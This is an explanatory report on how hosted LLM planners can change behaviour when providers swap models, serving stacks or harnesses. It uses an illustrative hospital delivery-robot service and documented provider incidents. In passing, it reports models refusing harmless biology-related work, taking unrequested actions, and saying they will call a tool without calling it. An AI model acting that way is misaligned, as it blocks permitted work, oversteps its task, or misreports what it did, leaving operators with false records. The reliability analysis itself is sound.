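# Reliability risks of hosted LLM planners when the provider changes the model

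## How a hosted language model is used as a planner

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that turns a starting situation into a desired one. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a package that has to reach London by truck. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. A planner is the component that produces a plan from a goal and a description of the situation.

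For decades the usual planner was a classical planner, a search program that needs a specialist to write a formal description of the possible actions and the goal. A large language model (LLM) accepts the problem in ordinary English, which *LASP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes as promising when people state their goals vaguely or the software can observe only part of its surroundings. The strongest LLMs are hosted models, which run on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Customers send requests to the model through an API, an agreed format for communication between programs, and never hold a copy of it. The provider can therefore change the planner while the customer's code stays the same.

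A planner needs other software around it. The planning pipeline consists of the planner, its prompts (the instructions sent with each request), its tools, its checks and the software that carries out the plan.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to ask the model for the whole plan at once. Corrêa and colleagues tested this on 360 new tasks in eight domains and ran every answer through a plan validator, a program that checks whether a plan is executable, obeys the constraints and reaches the goal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini did worse than the classical planner in some domains, including Transport, the one closest to delivery work, where it solved 30 of 45 tasks and the planner solved 33, and Rovers, where it solved 16 and the planner 31. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati,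 Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Gemini's overall result overtakes that paper's main claim, that LLMs can't plan, but its advice to put outside checkers around the model still holds, because an LLM gives no guarantee that its plan is valid.

Software can check all of a complete plan before anything moves. *OSDAG* (2026), a system for several cooperating robots, typically calls its model once and rejects any task that gives a robot an object it cannot reach or an action it cannot perform. *HATS* (2026), which controls robot arms through the hosted model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stores a checked plan as a template to save time and API fees. A stored plan also stays the same when the model changes. The drawback of a complete plan is that its actions are fixed before the system has seen any results, as *Long-Horizon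 Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) explains. For example, if a lift breaks down at step 6 of a 20-step plan, the remaining steps may be useless.

The second arrangement has the model choose one action at a time. In ReAct, the 2022 method that set this pattern, the model writes some reasoning, names an action, receives the result and repeats. Each choice is based on the latest result, but *As Expected?* (2026) points out that the model must process its context and reason again for every action, so longer tasks require more computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that such a system can get stuck in loops. The arrangement has two further drawbacks if the provider changes the model. No complete plan exists to check in advance, and a job that takes 20 calls can begin under one version of the model and finish under another.

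In many systems, one component writes a plan and another carries it out step by step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common version in which nothing forces the second component to follow the plan. Checking the written plan is then of limited use for predicting what the system will do.

In the third arrangement, the model only translates the problem into a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a classical planner does the search. A PDDL domain file lists the actions with their conditions and effects, and a problem file gives the starting facts and the goal. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a model writes, tests and repairs these files, starting from prose that leaves out the conditions and effects. This method produced workable plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 74.5% for direct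 planning and at most 45.3% for the paper's adaptations of earlier translation methods.

Translation helps some models much more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it to raise GPT-5.4's success on one set of logistics problems from 49.3% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 96.8% to 97.5%, which is no real difference. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that translation can break down when a short description expands into a very large formal one. The classical planner's guarantee covers only the description it receives, so if the model omits the rule that a medicine must stay cold, the planner can return a formally correct plan that spoils the medicine.

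### A hospital delivery service

Take a hospital, invented for illustration, with a small fleet of delivery robots. The setting is realistic: *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) reviews robots that carry medicines, infusion fluids, lab samples and surgical instruments, and models that turn requests into structured sequences of actions. Every half hour the hospital's program sends a hosted model the stock levels, the open requests from the wards and the position of each robot. The model returns a 20-step plan, so this is the first arrangement. Each step is a tool call, a structured message that names a function in the hospital's software and supplies its inputs. Steps 6 to 9 might read:

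```json
[
  {"step": 6, "tool": "go_to",
   "args": {"robot": "R2", "place": "pharmacy"}},
  {"step": 7, "tool": "load",
   "args": {"robot": "R2", "item": "insulin", "units": 10, "box": "cold"}},
  {"step": 8, "tool": "go_to",
   "args": {"robot": "R2", "place": "ward_4"}},
  {"step": 9, "tool": "hand_over",
   "args": {"robot": "R2", "item": "insulin", "to": "nurse_on_duty"}}
]
```

The validator goes through the steps in order, tracking the situation after each one. At step 7, it checks that R2 is at the pharmacy with a cold box and that the pharmacy has ten units. After step 20, it checks that the plan has served every urgent request. If every check passes, the hospital's software sends the steps to the robots. Otherwise, the plan goes back to the model with a list of errors, or to a member of staff.

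The closest documented counterpart is the system described in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026). An operator types a command, a model returns a plan in JSON (the structured text format shown above), software checks the plan, and twenty simulated robots carry it out. Correctly formatted plans could still be wrong. In three of 13 simulation runs with a language model, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup already assigned to another robot. In a separate session, the operator asked for a column, and a plan that passed the structural check lined the robots up side by side. The hospital faces the same risk. A plan that takes the insulin to ward 7 instead of ward 4 would pass any check of format and stock, and only a comparison with the original request would catch the error.

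Tuzov and colleagues also note that exact model snapshots and complete serving configurations are unavailable for their benchmark. Tracing a single request shows why these records are hard to get.

### One request, from the hospital's code to the model and back

| Stage | What happens | Who besides the hospital can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Combines instructions, tool definitions and stock figures into a request | Nobody, if the hospital runs its own; the provider, if the hospital rents one |
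| Name lookup | Matches the model name to one version of the model | The provider |
| Routing and input filters | Choose a machine and screen the text | The provider, and any reseller in between |
| Weights | Give a probability to each possible next piece of text | The provider, by putting other weights behind the name |
| Sampling and output filters | Pick the text piece by piece and screen it | The provider |
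| Parser, validator, robots | Read, check and carry out the plan | Nobody, if the hospital runs them itself |

The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), memory handling, tool definitions and default settings. A customer can write its own harness or rent one. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company began offering agents with a harness that it manages itself. On 30 October it changed a default in that harness so that compaction, the shortening of a long history to fit the model, runs in the background unless the customer switches it off. Google also renamed the built-in tools of its Antigravity agent in September, but it released the result under a new version name, according to its Gemini API changelog (Google, 2026).

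The model name can be a snapshot's identifier or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, and each snapshot has its own identifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can repoint from one snapshot to another. For instance, the auto-updated aliases in Google Cloud's *model versions* guide move automatically to each new stable model. Pinning a model means calling it by an identifier that the provider says will always refer to the same snapshot.

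A model's name alone does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

The serving stack is everything between the request and the weights: routing, hardware, numerical code, sampling and safety filters. Pinning a model version does not freeze this stack. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID, but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI introduced monitoring with GPT-6 Astra that can stop a conversation for review, so the hospital could lose a planning session even if the weights had not changed.

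A reseller adds another party between the user and the host. Tuzov and colleagues reached their hosted models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosts. They had to repeat some test cases after transport errors, so the results recorded under one model may come from several routes.

### Silent changes and ordinary variation

A silent change alters the model behaviour that a caller receives, while the caller sends the same model name and its software gets no signal of the change. A change can be public and still be silent, because the definition depends only on what the running program can detect.

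Suppose the hospital's code calls `gemini-3.7-flash`. Since 8 October 2026, Google has routed such requests to `gemini-3.8-flash`, a change it announced in its changelog. An engineer who reads the changelog can run tests and update the name, but the program that plans the 3 a.m. delivery has no access to it and receives a plan as usual. Outright retirement of a model is much easier to notice, because requests to a withdrawn name fail with an error that any program can catch. Users may also get advance notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) shows that users of older image models got six months' warning of their removal.

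Providers make other changes without notice, so customers have to detect them from the model's behaviour unless the provider explains them later. Anthropic tells customers that if they see unexpected differences in a previously stable model ID, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

Plans can also differ when the provider has changed nothing. If the hospital sends the same request twice within a minute, one plan may visit ward 4 first and the other ward 7, because the sampling step normally involves chance. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes model outputs as inherently variable. Test scores also show this variation. La Malfa and colleagues put Gemini 3 Flash at 84.4% on a set of meeting-planning problems, give or take 4.1 points over three runs. A single odd plan is therefore weak evidence that the provider changed anything. In a hospital, mistaking a real change for chance is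 probably more dangerous than the reverse, because staff may keep dispatching robots.

### Why providers change models

Providers have good reasons to keep changing what they serve, most clearly safety, and customers share many of them. If a provider finds that a model follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a delivery note, it can add a filter that protects every customer the same day. Waiting for each customer to opt in would leave some vulnerable for longer, and a detailed announcement could help attackers find the weakness.

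Some changes repair or improve the product. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two GPT-6 models. It kept the models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A hospital that counts stock from photographs of its shelves would want this fix. Google presented Gemini 3.6 Flash as better at planning than 3.5 Flash, cheaper, and less wordy, after developers had complained about wordiness. It later redirected requests from the older model to the newer one. A model that is better on average can still do worse on particular tasks, and the provider has no way to test the hospital's tasks.

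Speed, cost and hardware also give providers reasons to change the models they host. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced its priority service with a faster mode and automatically moved requests tagged for the old service to the new one. Every old model that a provider keeps running also occupies chips that newer models could use. In September 2026 Google restricted its 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, to keep enough capacity for both old and new applications. When a provider withdraws a model, it can let requests fail or send them to a successor. Many customers will prefer the successor to an outage, though a hospital with a weak validator might be safer if the requests fail.

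## Cases in which behaviour changed under an unchanged model name

Providers have changed the model, the serving stack and the harness without changing the model name. Pinning can protect only against changes to the model itself.

### A different model behind the name

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, routinely releases new models under existing names. Its *Change Log* lists ten new versions under the name `deepseek-chat` between May 2024 and December 2025, two of them a week apart.

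DeepSeek did the same with its V4 models in 2026. It launched previews in April as `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-v4-pro`, then replaced them with the finished models under the same names, Flash on 31 July and Pro on 13 August. DeepSeek (2026) wrote in its notice for the Pro release that "Model names remain unchanged". The finished Flash had the same architecture and size as the preview. DeepSeek had redone only the post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model follows instructions and uses tools. A planner needs both skills, so redoing post-training alone could change its plans.

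Every customer who called these names got the new models, and some may have got them before DeepSeek announced them. On 12 August, the software developer Simon Willison reported in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026) that the new Pro was available through the API, but he could find no obvious announcement page. DeepSeek's log entry is dated 13 August, though the time difference between China and America may account for some of that gap.

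DeepSeek made a larger swap on 10 September, when it released V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture, under the new name `deepseek-flash`. It retired V4 Flash the same day and sent requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to the new model. DeepSeek (2026) announced that requests for V4 Pro would also go to the new model from 14 September. A Hacker News user, lionkor (2026), posted DeepSeek's email to its API customers in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, and TechNode reported the same plan. The email went out on a Thursday and the switch was due at noon Beijing time the following Monday, so customers had two working days to test the replacement.

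DeepSeek then dropped the plan for V4 Pro, but not for V4 Flash. In its change log, the company confirmed that it had decided to keep offering V4 Pro after 14 September "in response to user demand". The note is in the entry for 10 September, so the date of the reversal is unclear. DeepSeek gave no end date for the service and promised further notice of any change.

In its email, DeepSeek justified the plan by claiming that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro "across all key metrics". The scores in its log mostly support this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 and V4 Pro 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4 Pro scored 42.7 without tools, while V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. A customer whose tasks resembled the exam could have got worse results after the upgrade, even though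 V4.1 Flash did better on most tests.

On 17 October, DeepSeek also put another version behind the newer name, `deepseek-flash`, 37 days after introducing that name. The company said the new version produced shorter outputs and advised users of DeepSeek's own harness to upgrade the harness too.

Pinning would have prevented all these swaps, but the log lists no dated names for the V4 models on DeepSeek's own API. Customers could find dated names elsewhere, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models and other companies can run them. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page offers the August model under a dated identifier. CloudBase (2026), a reseller, offers the July version of V4 Flash as `deepseek-v4-flash-0731`. CloudBase planned to switch customers of an older version to this one automatically if they had not moved by 27 September, so customers there still had to use the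 dated name to avoid further swaps.

### A dated name that moved

Google's redirect of May 2025 is more troubling for anyone who relies on pinned model names, because the redirected name contained a date. Google had released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 4 April. On 6 May it released a successor ending in `05-06` and pointed the older name at it, as its changelog and announcement confirm. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the product manager Logan Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that "no action is required to use the improved model". The improvements he listed included fewer errors in tool calls and a higher rate of calling tools when needed, so the change could affect every step of the hospital's plan.

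On 26 June Google redirected both dated names again, to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. Within twelve weeks, three versions of the model had answered requests for the version dated 25 March.

The notice was easy to miss because it came near the end of a post about coding features. Willison (2025) rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name before reading that far and finding that the old name already led to the same model. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer described spending hours looking for a fault in their own code. They had requested the March model, but the response's `modelVersion` field named the May one. Weeks after the redirect, another customer wrote "We're using it" about the March model in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) and asked when Google would withdraw it.

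A program could have detected this redirect on its first call by comparing `modelVersion` with the model name it had requested. Many programs probably ignored the field, so the change was silent for them.

The same date in a model name could also refer to different models on different Google services. On 7 May, a developer found that the free experimental name, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, still returned the March version (*What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?*, 2025). A contributor to *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* then tested Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. The contributor fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. The contributor then compared the responses' text, length and logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces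 of words). On Vertex AI, the March and May names gave completely different results, while the paid and free March names gave identical ones. The contributor did not include the underlying data, but the method is much better than comparing impressions, and the results suggest that Vertex AI still served the original model under the March names.

Several developers in the thread reported harm. One said that their company's internal tests were failing in many cases, and another had to rewrite system prompts to recover part of the old behaviour. These reports are weak evidence by themselves, but Google later accepted part of the complaint. According to a reposted news report, *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kilpatrick said in June that the next version closed the gap on "03-25 regressions". A regression is a task that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

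Google has continued to redirect old names. In February 2026 it warned that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 9 March. That day it withdrew the model but redirected the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a customer who expected requests to fail would have received plans from a different model. In October it redirected `gemini-3.7-flash`, which it had declared ready for general use only eight weeks earlier.

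Customers who used the March 2025 name on the Gemini API had pinned the model in the usual way. Pinning failed because a date in a model name does not by itself commit the provider to keeping the weights fixed, and providers' written commitments differ. Moving to Vertex AI would have helped, at least for a time.

### Faults in the serving stack

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three faults in the company's serving stack made its Claude models give worse answers under their usual names in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimisations, so faults can arise in more places.

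| Fault | Models it reached | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout by 18 September |
| Servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault removed likely tokens | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

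The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context window. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault far more common. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

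These are percentages of requests, and a planner that chooses one action at a time makes many requests per job. If each request independently has a probability *p* of going to the wrong server, the chance that a 20-request job includes at least one such request is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. That is about 15% at the initial rate and 97% at the peak.

However, the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. With sticky routing, fewer jobs are affected, but those jobs get many bad calls in a row, which is probably worse for a planner. A model can often correct a single bad step after receiving the result, but it is less likely to do so if the next steps come from the same faulty server.

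A wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers caused the corruption fault. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. In the hospital's service, the parser would usually reject a plan with a stray character in its JSON structure. It could still accept a plan with a wrong but valid word, such as the name of another ward.

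The compiler fault affected the step in which the server selects a token using the probabilities that the model computes. This step considers only the most likely tokens, typically enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and picks among them in proportion to their probabilities. To find these tokens, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, whose designers had accepted possible mistakes among the least likely tokens in exchange for speed. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server handles together), the operation sometimes dropped the most likely token.

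Suppose the model is about to write the insulin's destination and gives "ward_4" a probability of 97%, "ward_7" 2% and "ward_2" 1%. If the software loses "ward_4", it will pick "ward_7" about two times in three and "ward_2" otherwise. The robot then goes to the wrong ward, even though the weights are intact and the model gave the correct ward by far the highest probability.

An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. Anthropic's models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler that translates the code for the TPU converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Rounding can change which of two nearly equal numbers is larger, so different parts of the software could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed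 they had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed the flaw in approximate top-k.

The fault was also hard to reproduce, because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and accepted a small loss of speed.

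Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could explain them. The company opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the first misrouted requests. On 9 September, it reported in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had resolved two faults, and it credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them. Three days later, it found that one of the two faults had also affected Opus 3.

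Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. Privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. He noted that the published test for the compiler fault only printed its results, so a person would have to read them to see whether it had failed.

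Pinning a snapshot would not have prevented these faults, because they lay outside the weights. Using the model through another company helped much more. Amazon's hosted-model service, Bedrock, misrouted at most 0.18% of its Sonnet 4 requests, and Vertex AI less than 0.0004%. The other two faults did not affect either service.

### New defaults and a bug in the harness

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that reduced the quality of Claude Code. They also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same harness, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the changes and states that they did not affect the API. A hospital whose planner sent its own prompts directly to the model through the API would therefore have avoided these changes, but one that had built its planner with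 the Agent SDK could have had problems.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium. This setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Some users had complained that long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. The company explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. After complaints, it restored the high default on 7 April. The change was public, but nobody would see the dialog box during a scheduled planning job.

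**Deleted reasoning.** On 26 March Anthropic changed the harness to delete the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Anthropic normally caches the text of a recent conversation so that the model does not have to process all of it again at each turn. The cache drops the text after a period of inactivity, and the next request then costs more. Because of a bug, the harness repeated the deletion at every later turn and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until 10 April.

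This was probably the most dangerous of the three for a multi-step plan, because the reasoning often contains the only record of why the model chose a step. Suppose the hospital's planner works one action at a time. At step 3, the model's reasoning identifies R2 as having the only working cold box and concludes that it should be kept free for the insulin. The job then waits 70 minutes for a pharmacist's approval. When it resumes, the model's context still includes the earlier tool calls and their results, but not the reason for leaving R2 idle, so the model may send R2 to collect linen. A validator that checks each step separately will accept this because the action is legal, and the problem appears only when the insulin is ready and no cold box is available.

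Users described this loss as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. A planner that writes its whole plan in one response would have been much less affected, because it does not rely on reasoning from earlier calls. Each deletion also changed the stored conversation, so the cache no longer matched it and the model had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

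On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Anthropic then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effects. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The drop is small, and it does not show how much any particular planner lost.

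Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The company initially told users that the problems came from changes it had listed in its public changelog, according to Fortune (2026). It published the full explanation on 23 April, 13 days after fixing the deletion bug and seven weeks after the first change.

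The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which tests rarely include. Staff were using different builds from the public, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public build, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

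Pinning the model would not have helped here either. A customer who had set the reasoning effort explicitly would probably have avoided the lower default. Freezing the harness version could have kept out later changes, but a customer who froze an affected version would have kept the deletion bug, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.101.

A harness can also use more than one model. InfoQ (2026) reported complaints that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that only detailed logs revealed this. Anthropic's explanation does not address these complaints. If they are accurate, pinning the main model does not prevent another model from doing part of the work.

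### Anthropic's denial, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic wrote in April 2026, "We never intentionally degrade our models." In its 2025 postmortem, the company also denied lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical explanations fit these statements. Stray Thai characters, for instance, look much more like a fault than a way to save money.

The denial is narrower than it may sound, however. Anthropic deliberately chose the lower reasoning effort to reduce delays, knowing that its own tests had shown slightly worse results, and later called the decision a mistake. The model itself had not changed, so the denial can be literally true even though users received worse answers by default. The distinction makes little difference to a customer, who cares about the quality of the plan.

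Outsiders can send the same tasks repeatedly and compare the results, read any version field in the response, and record delays, token counts and costs. With a rented harness, they can also check its version and settings. They cannot see which weights or numerical code handled a request, or why the provider made a change. Only Anthropic could count the misrouted requests, so it is the only source for the figures of 0.8% and 16%, and for the results of its internal evaluations. Some researchers systematically measure hosted services from outside, but they can detect a change in behaviour more easily than they can identify its cause.

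User complaints are weak evidence of a change. Model outputs vary by chance, and people are more likely to write about a bad session than an ordinary one. Complaints also come without a count of the sessions that went well. Users may have moved on to harder tasks or changed their prompts, and after reading that a model has become worse, they may notice mistakes they would previously have ignored. Users also disagree with each other. In the Gemini thread, some thought the May model followed instructions better than the March one and others thought it worse, and they were similarly divided over the June version.

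Complaints were nevertheless the earliest public sign of trouble in both Anthropic episodes. The useful ones included something another person could check, such as a reproducible prompt or the `modelVersion` field. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who observed that people working interactively notice a drop in quality and can correct course. An automated planner may produce no complaints at all, because the hospital's robots could start carrying out a 3 a.m. plan that nobody has read.

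The published cases are also a poor guide to which provider is most reliable. DeepSeek and Google announced their new models because they wanted customers to use them, but providers have less reason to publicise faults. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. It may therefore feature prominently among the documented faults because it was willing to explain them, and other providers may have had similar faults that outsiders never learned about.

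## How a changed model produces a different plan

When a provider changes the model, the hospital sees only a different reply to the same kind of request. Some differences cause the hospital's software to stop with an error. Others go unnoticed, and the robots carry out a worse plan.

| Change in the reply | Example at the hospital | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A format the parser cannot read | The model writes a sentence of explanation before the JSON | The parser stops with an error |
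| A refusal | The model declines to plan the transport of bacterial samples | The software stops if it checks for refusals |
| A question in place of a plan | The model asks which ward is more urgent | The parser stops, and at 3 a.m. nobody answers |
| A different tool or input | Step 8 sends R2 to ward 7 instead of ward 4 | The plan passes unless the validator compares it with the original request |
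| A different order or length | R2 collects linen before the insulin | The plan passes unless the validator checks delivery times |
| A dropped constraint | R2 crosses the children's ward at night | The plan passes unless the validator contains the rule |

### Failures that stop the software

An unreadable format is the easiest change to notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) rates a broken output format as both more likely than worse reasoning and easier for software to detect.

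The provider's server can also reject a request before the model writes anything. Suppose the hospital forces the model to answer through a tool called `submit_plan`, so that each part of the plan arrives in its own field. Claude Fable 5 accepts that setting, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 returns an HTTP 400 (invalid request) error. Planning stops, but an engineer can read the error and correct the setting.

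Other format problems come from shortcuts in the customer's own code. A program written for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched off may treat the first block of the response as the plan, but Fable 5.2 puts its reasoning there and the plan after it. The reasoning also counts towards the customer's limit on reply length, so if the limit is low, the model can reach it before writing any steps of the plan.

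A strict parser reports an error in both cases. A parser that tries to repair incomplete JSON is riskier, because it could turn a reply that broke off after step 14 into a well-formed 14-step plan. Only the validator's last check, that the plan serves every urgent request, would then catch the missing deliveries.

Software detects a refusal only if it checks for one. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model's safety filters, which target biology among other subjects, may also block harmless work in the life sciences. A request to move bacterial samples from a ward to the laboratory could trigger them. The response would then give `refusal` as the reason for stopping, so the hospital's program should check that field before it looks for a plan.

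Anthropic also lets customers automatically retry a declined request on another model. Deliveries continue, but the plan comes from a model that the hospital may never have tested and that does not receive Fable's earlier reasoning. A partial refusal is even harder to notice. If the model plans every delivery except the samples, the plan is readable and each step is legal, so the omission is visible only when someone compares the plan with the list of requests.

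Newer models may also ask a question where older ones guessed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and warns that it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Microsoft's *Understand model changes in GPT 5.1+* also lists asking clarifying questions among GPT-5.1's behaviors. The hospital's parser would reject such a question, which would delay the ward's insulin.

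OpenAI suggests prompts that push the model to act on its best understanding of the task. These prompts would reduce the number of stopped jobs, but a wrong guess about which ward needs the insulin is worse than stopping to ask. The hospital would probably do better to send such questions to the pharmacist on duty.

### Changes that pass unnoticed

A changed model can choose a different tool and still produce a legal plan. The customer's prompt is often part of the cause, because customers write prompts to correct the behaviour of an older model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the example of capitalised commands that a tool MUST be used. These suited models that called tools too rarely, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt and may call the tool too often. If the hospital had written such a command for a tool that asks a pharmacist to confirm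 stock, the new model might request confirmation for every box of bandages.

Models can also add actions or leave them out. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email, and that late in a long session it occasionally writes that it will call a tool but doesn't call it. The missing call matters most for a planner that chooses one action at a time, because a program that treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the job would record the delivery as complete while the insulin was still in the pharmacy.

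Changes in the order and length of plans are common enough that Microsoft lists them for customers who build agents from written instructions. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.0, agents could reorder, merge, invent or remove steps, or carry out parallel tasks one after another. Microsoft says this happens because GPT-5.0 followed instructions literally, while GPT-5.1 tries to infer the writer's intent and fills in whatever seems to be missing.

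Numbered lists are especially risky because a model can treat them as a strict sequence even if the writer didn't intend one. Suppose the hospital's prompt numbers the jobs of its three robots, and the new model version schedules them one after another. Three ten-minute trips then take 30 minutes. Every step is valid, so a validator that checks conditions but not times will approve the plan.

Sometimes the steps stay the same and only the delay changes. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default, while Fable 5.2 uses high. Anthropic notes that a request that omits the setting still succeeds, and only its cost, delay and results differ. Higher effort can cause problems, as reduced effort did in Claude Code. For example, a nurse may take the last ten units of insulin before a slow plan arrives.

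A dropped constraint is probably the most dangerous change for the hospital. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that a newer version of GPT-4 could follow instructions separately and still fail to combine them. On three simple text-editing instructions given separately, it performed within 4% of the older version. When asked both to remove quotation marks and to add a comma to each word, it performed 24% worse than the older version. A planning request may contain a dozen constraints.

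The validator enforces only the rules written into it. If the old model always kept robots out of the children's ward at night because of an instruction in the prompt, staff may never have noticed that the validator lacked the rule. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes such regressions as going undetected until users complain. At the hospital, the first complaint could come from a parent after a robot wakes their child.

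### Small errors in long plans

A slight loss of reliability per step can cause many long plans to fail. If each step is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent, and one wrong step makes the whole plan fail, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

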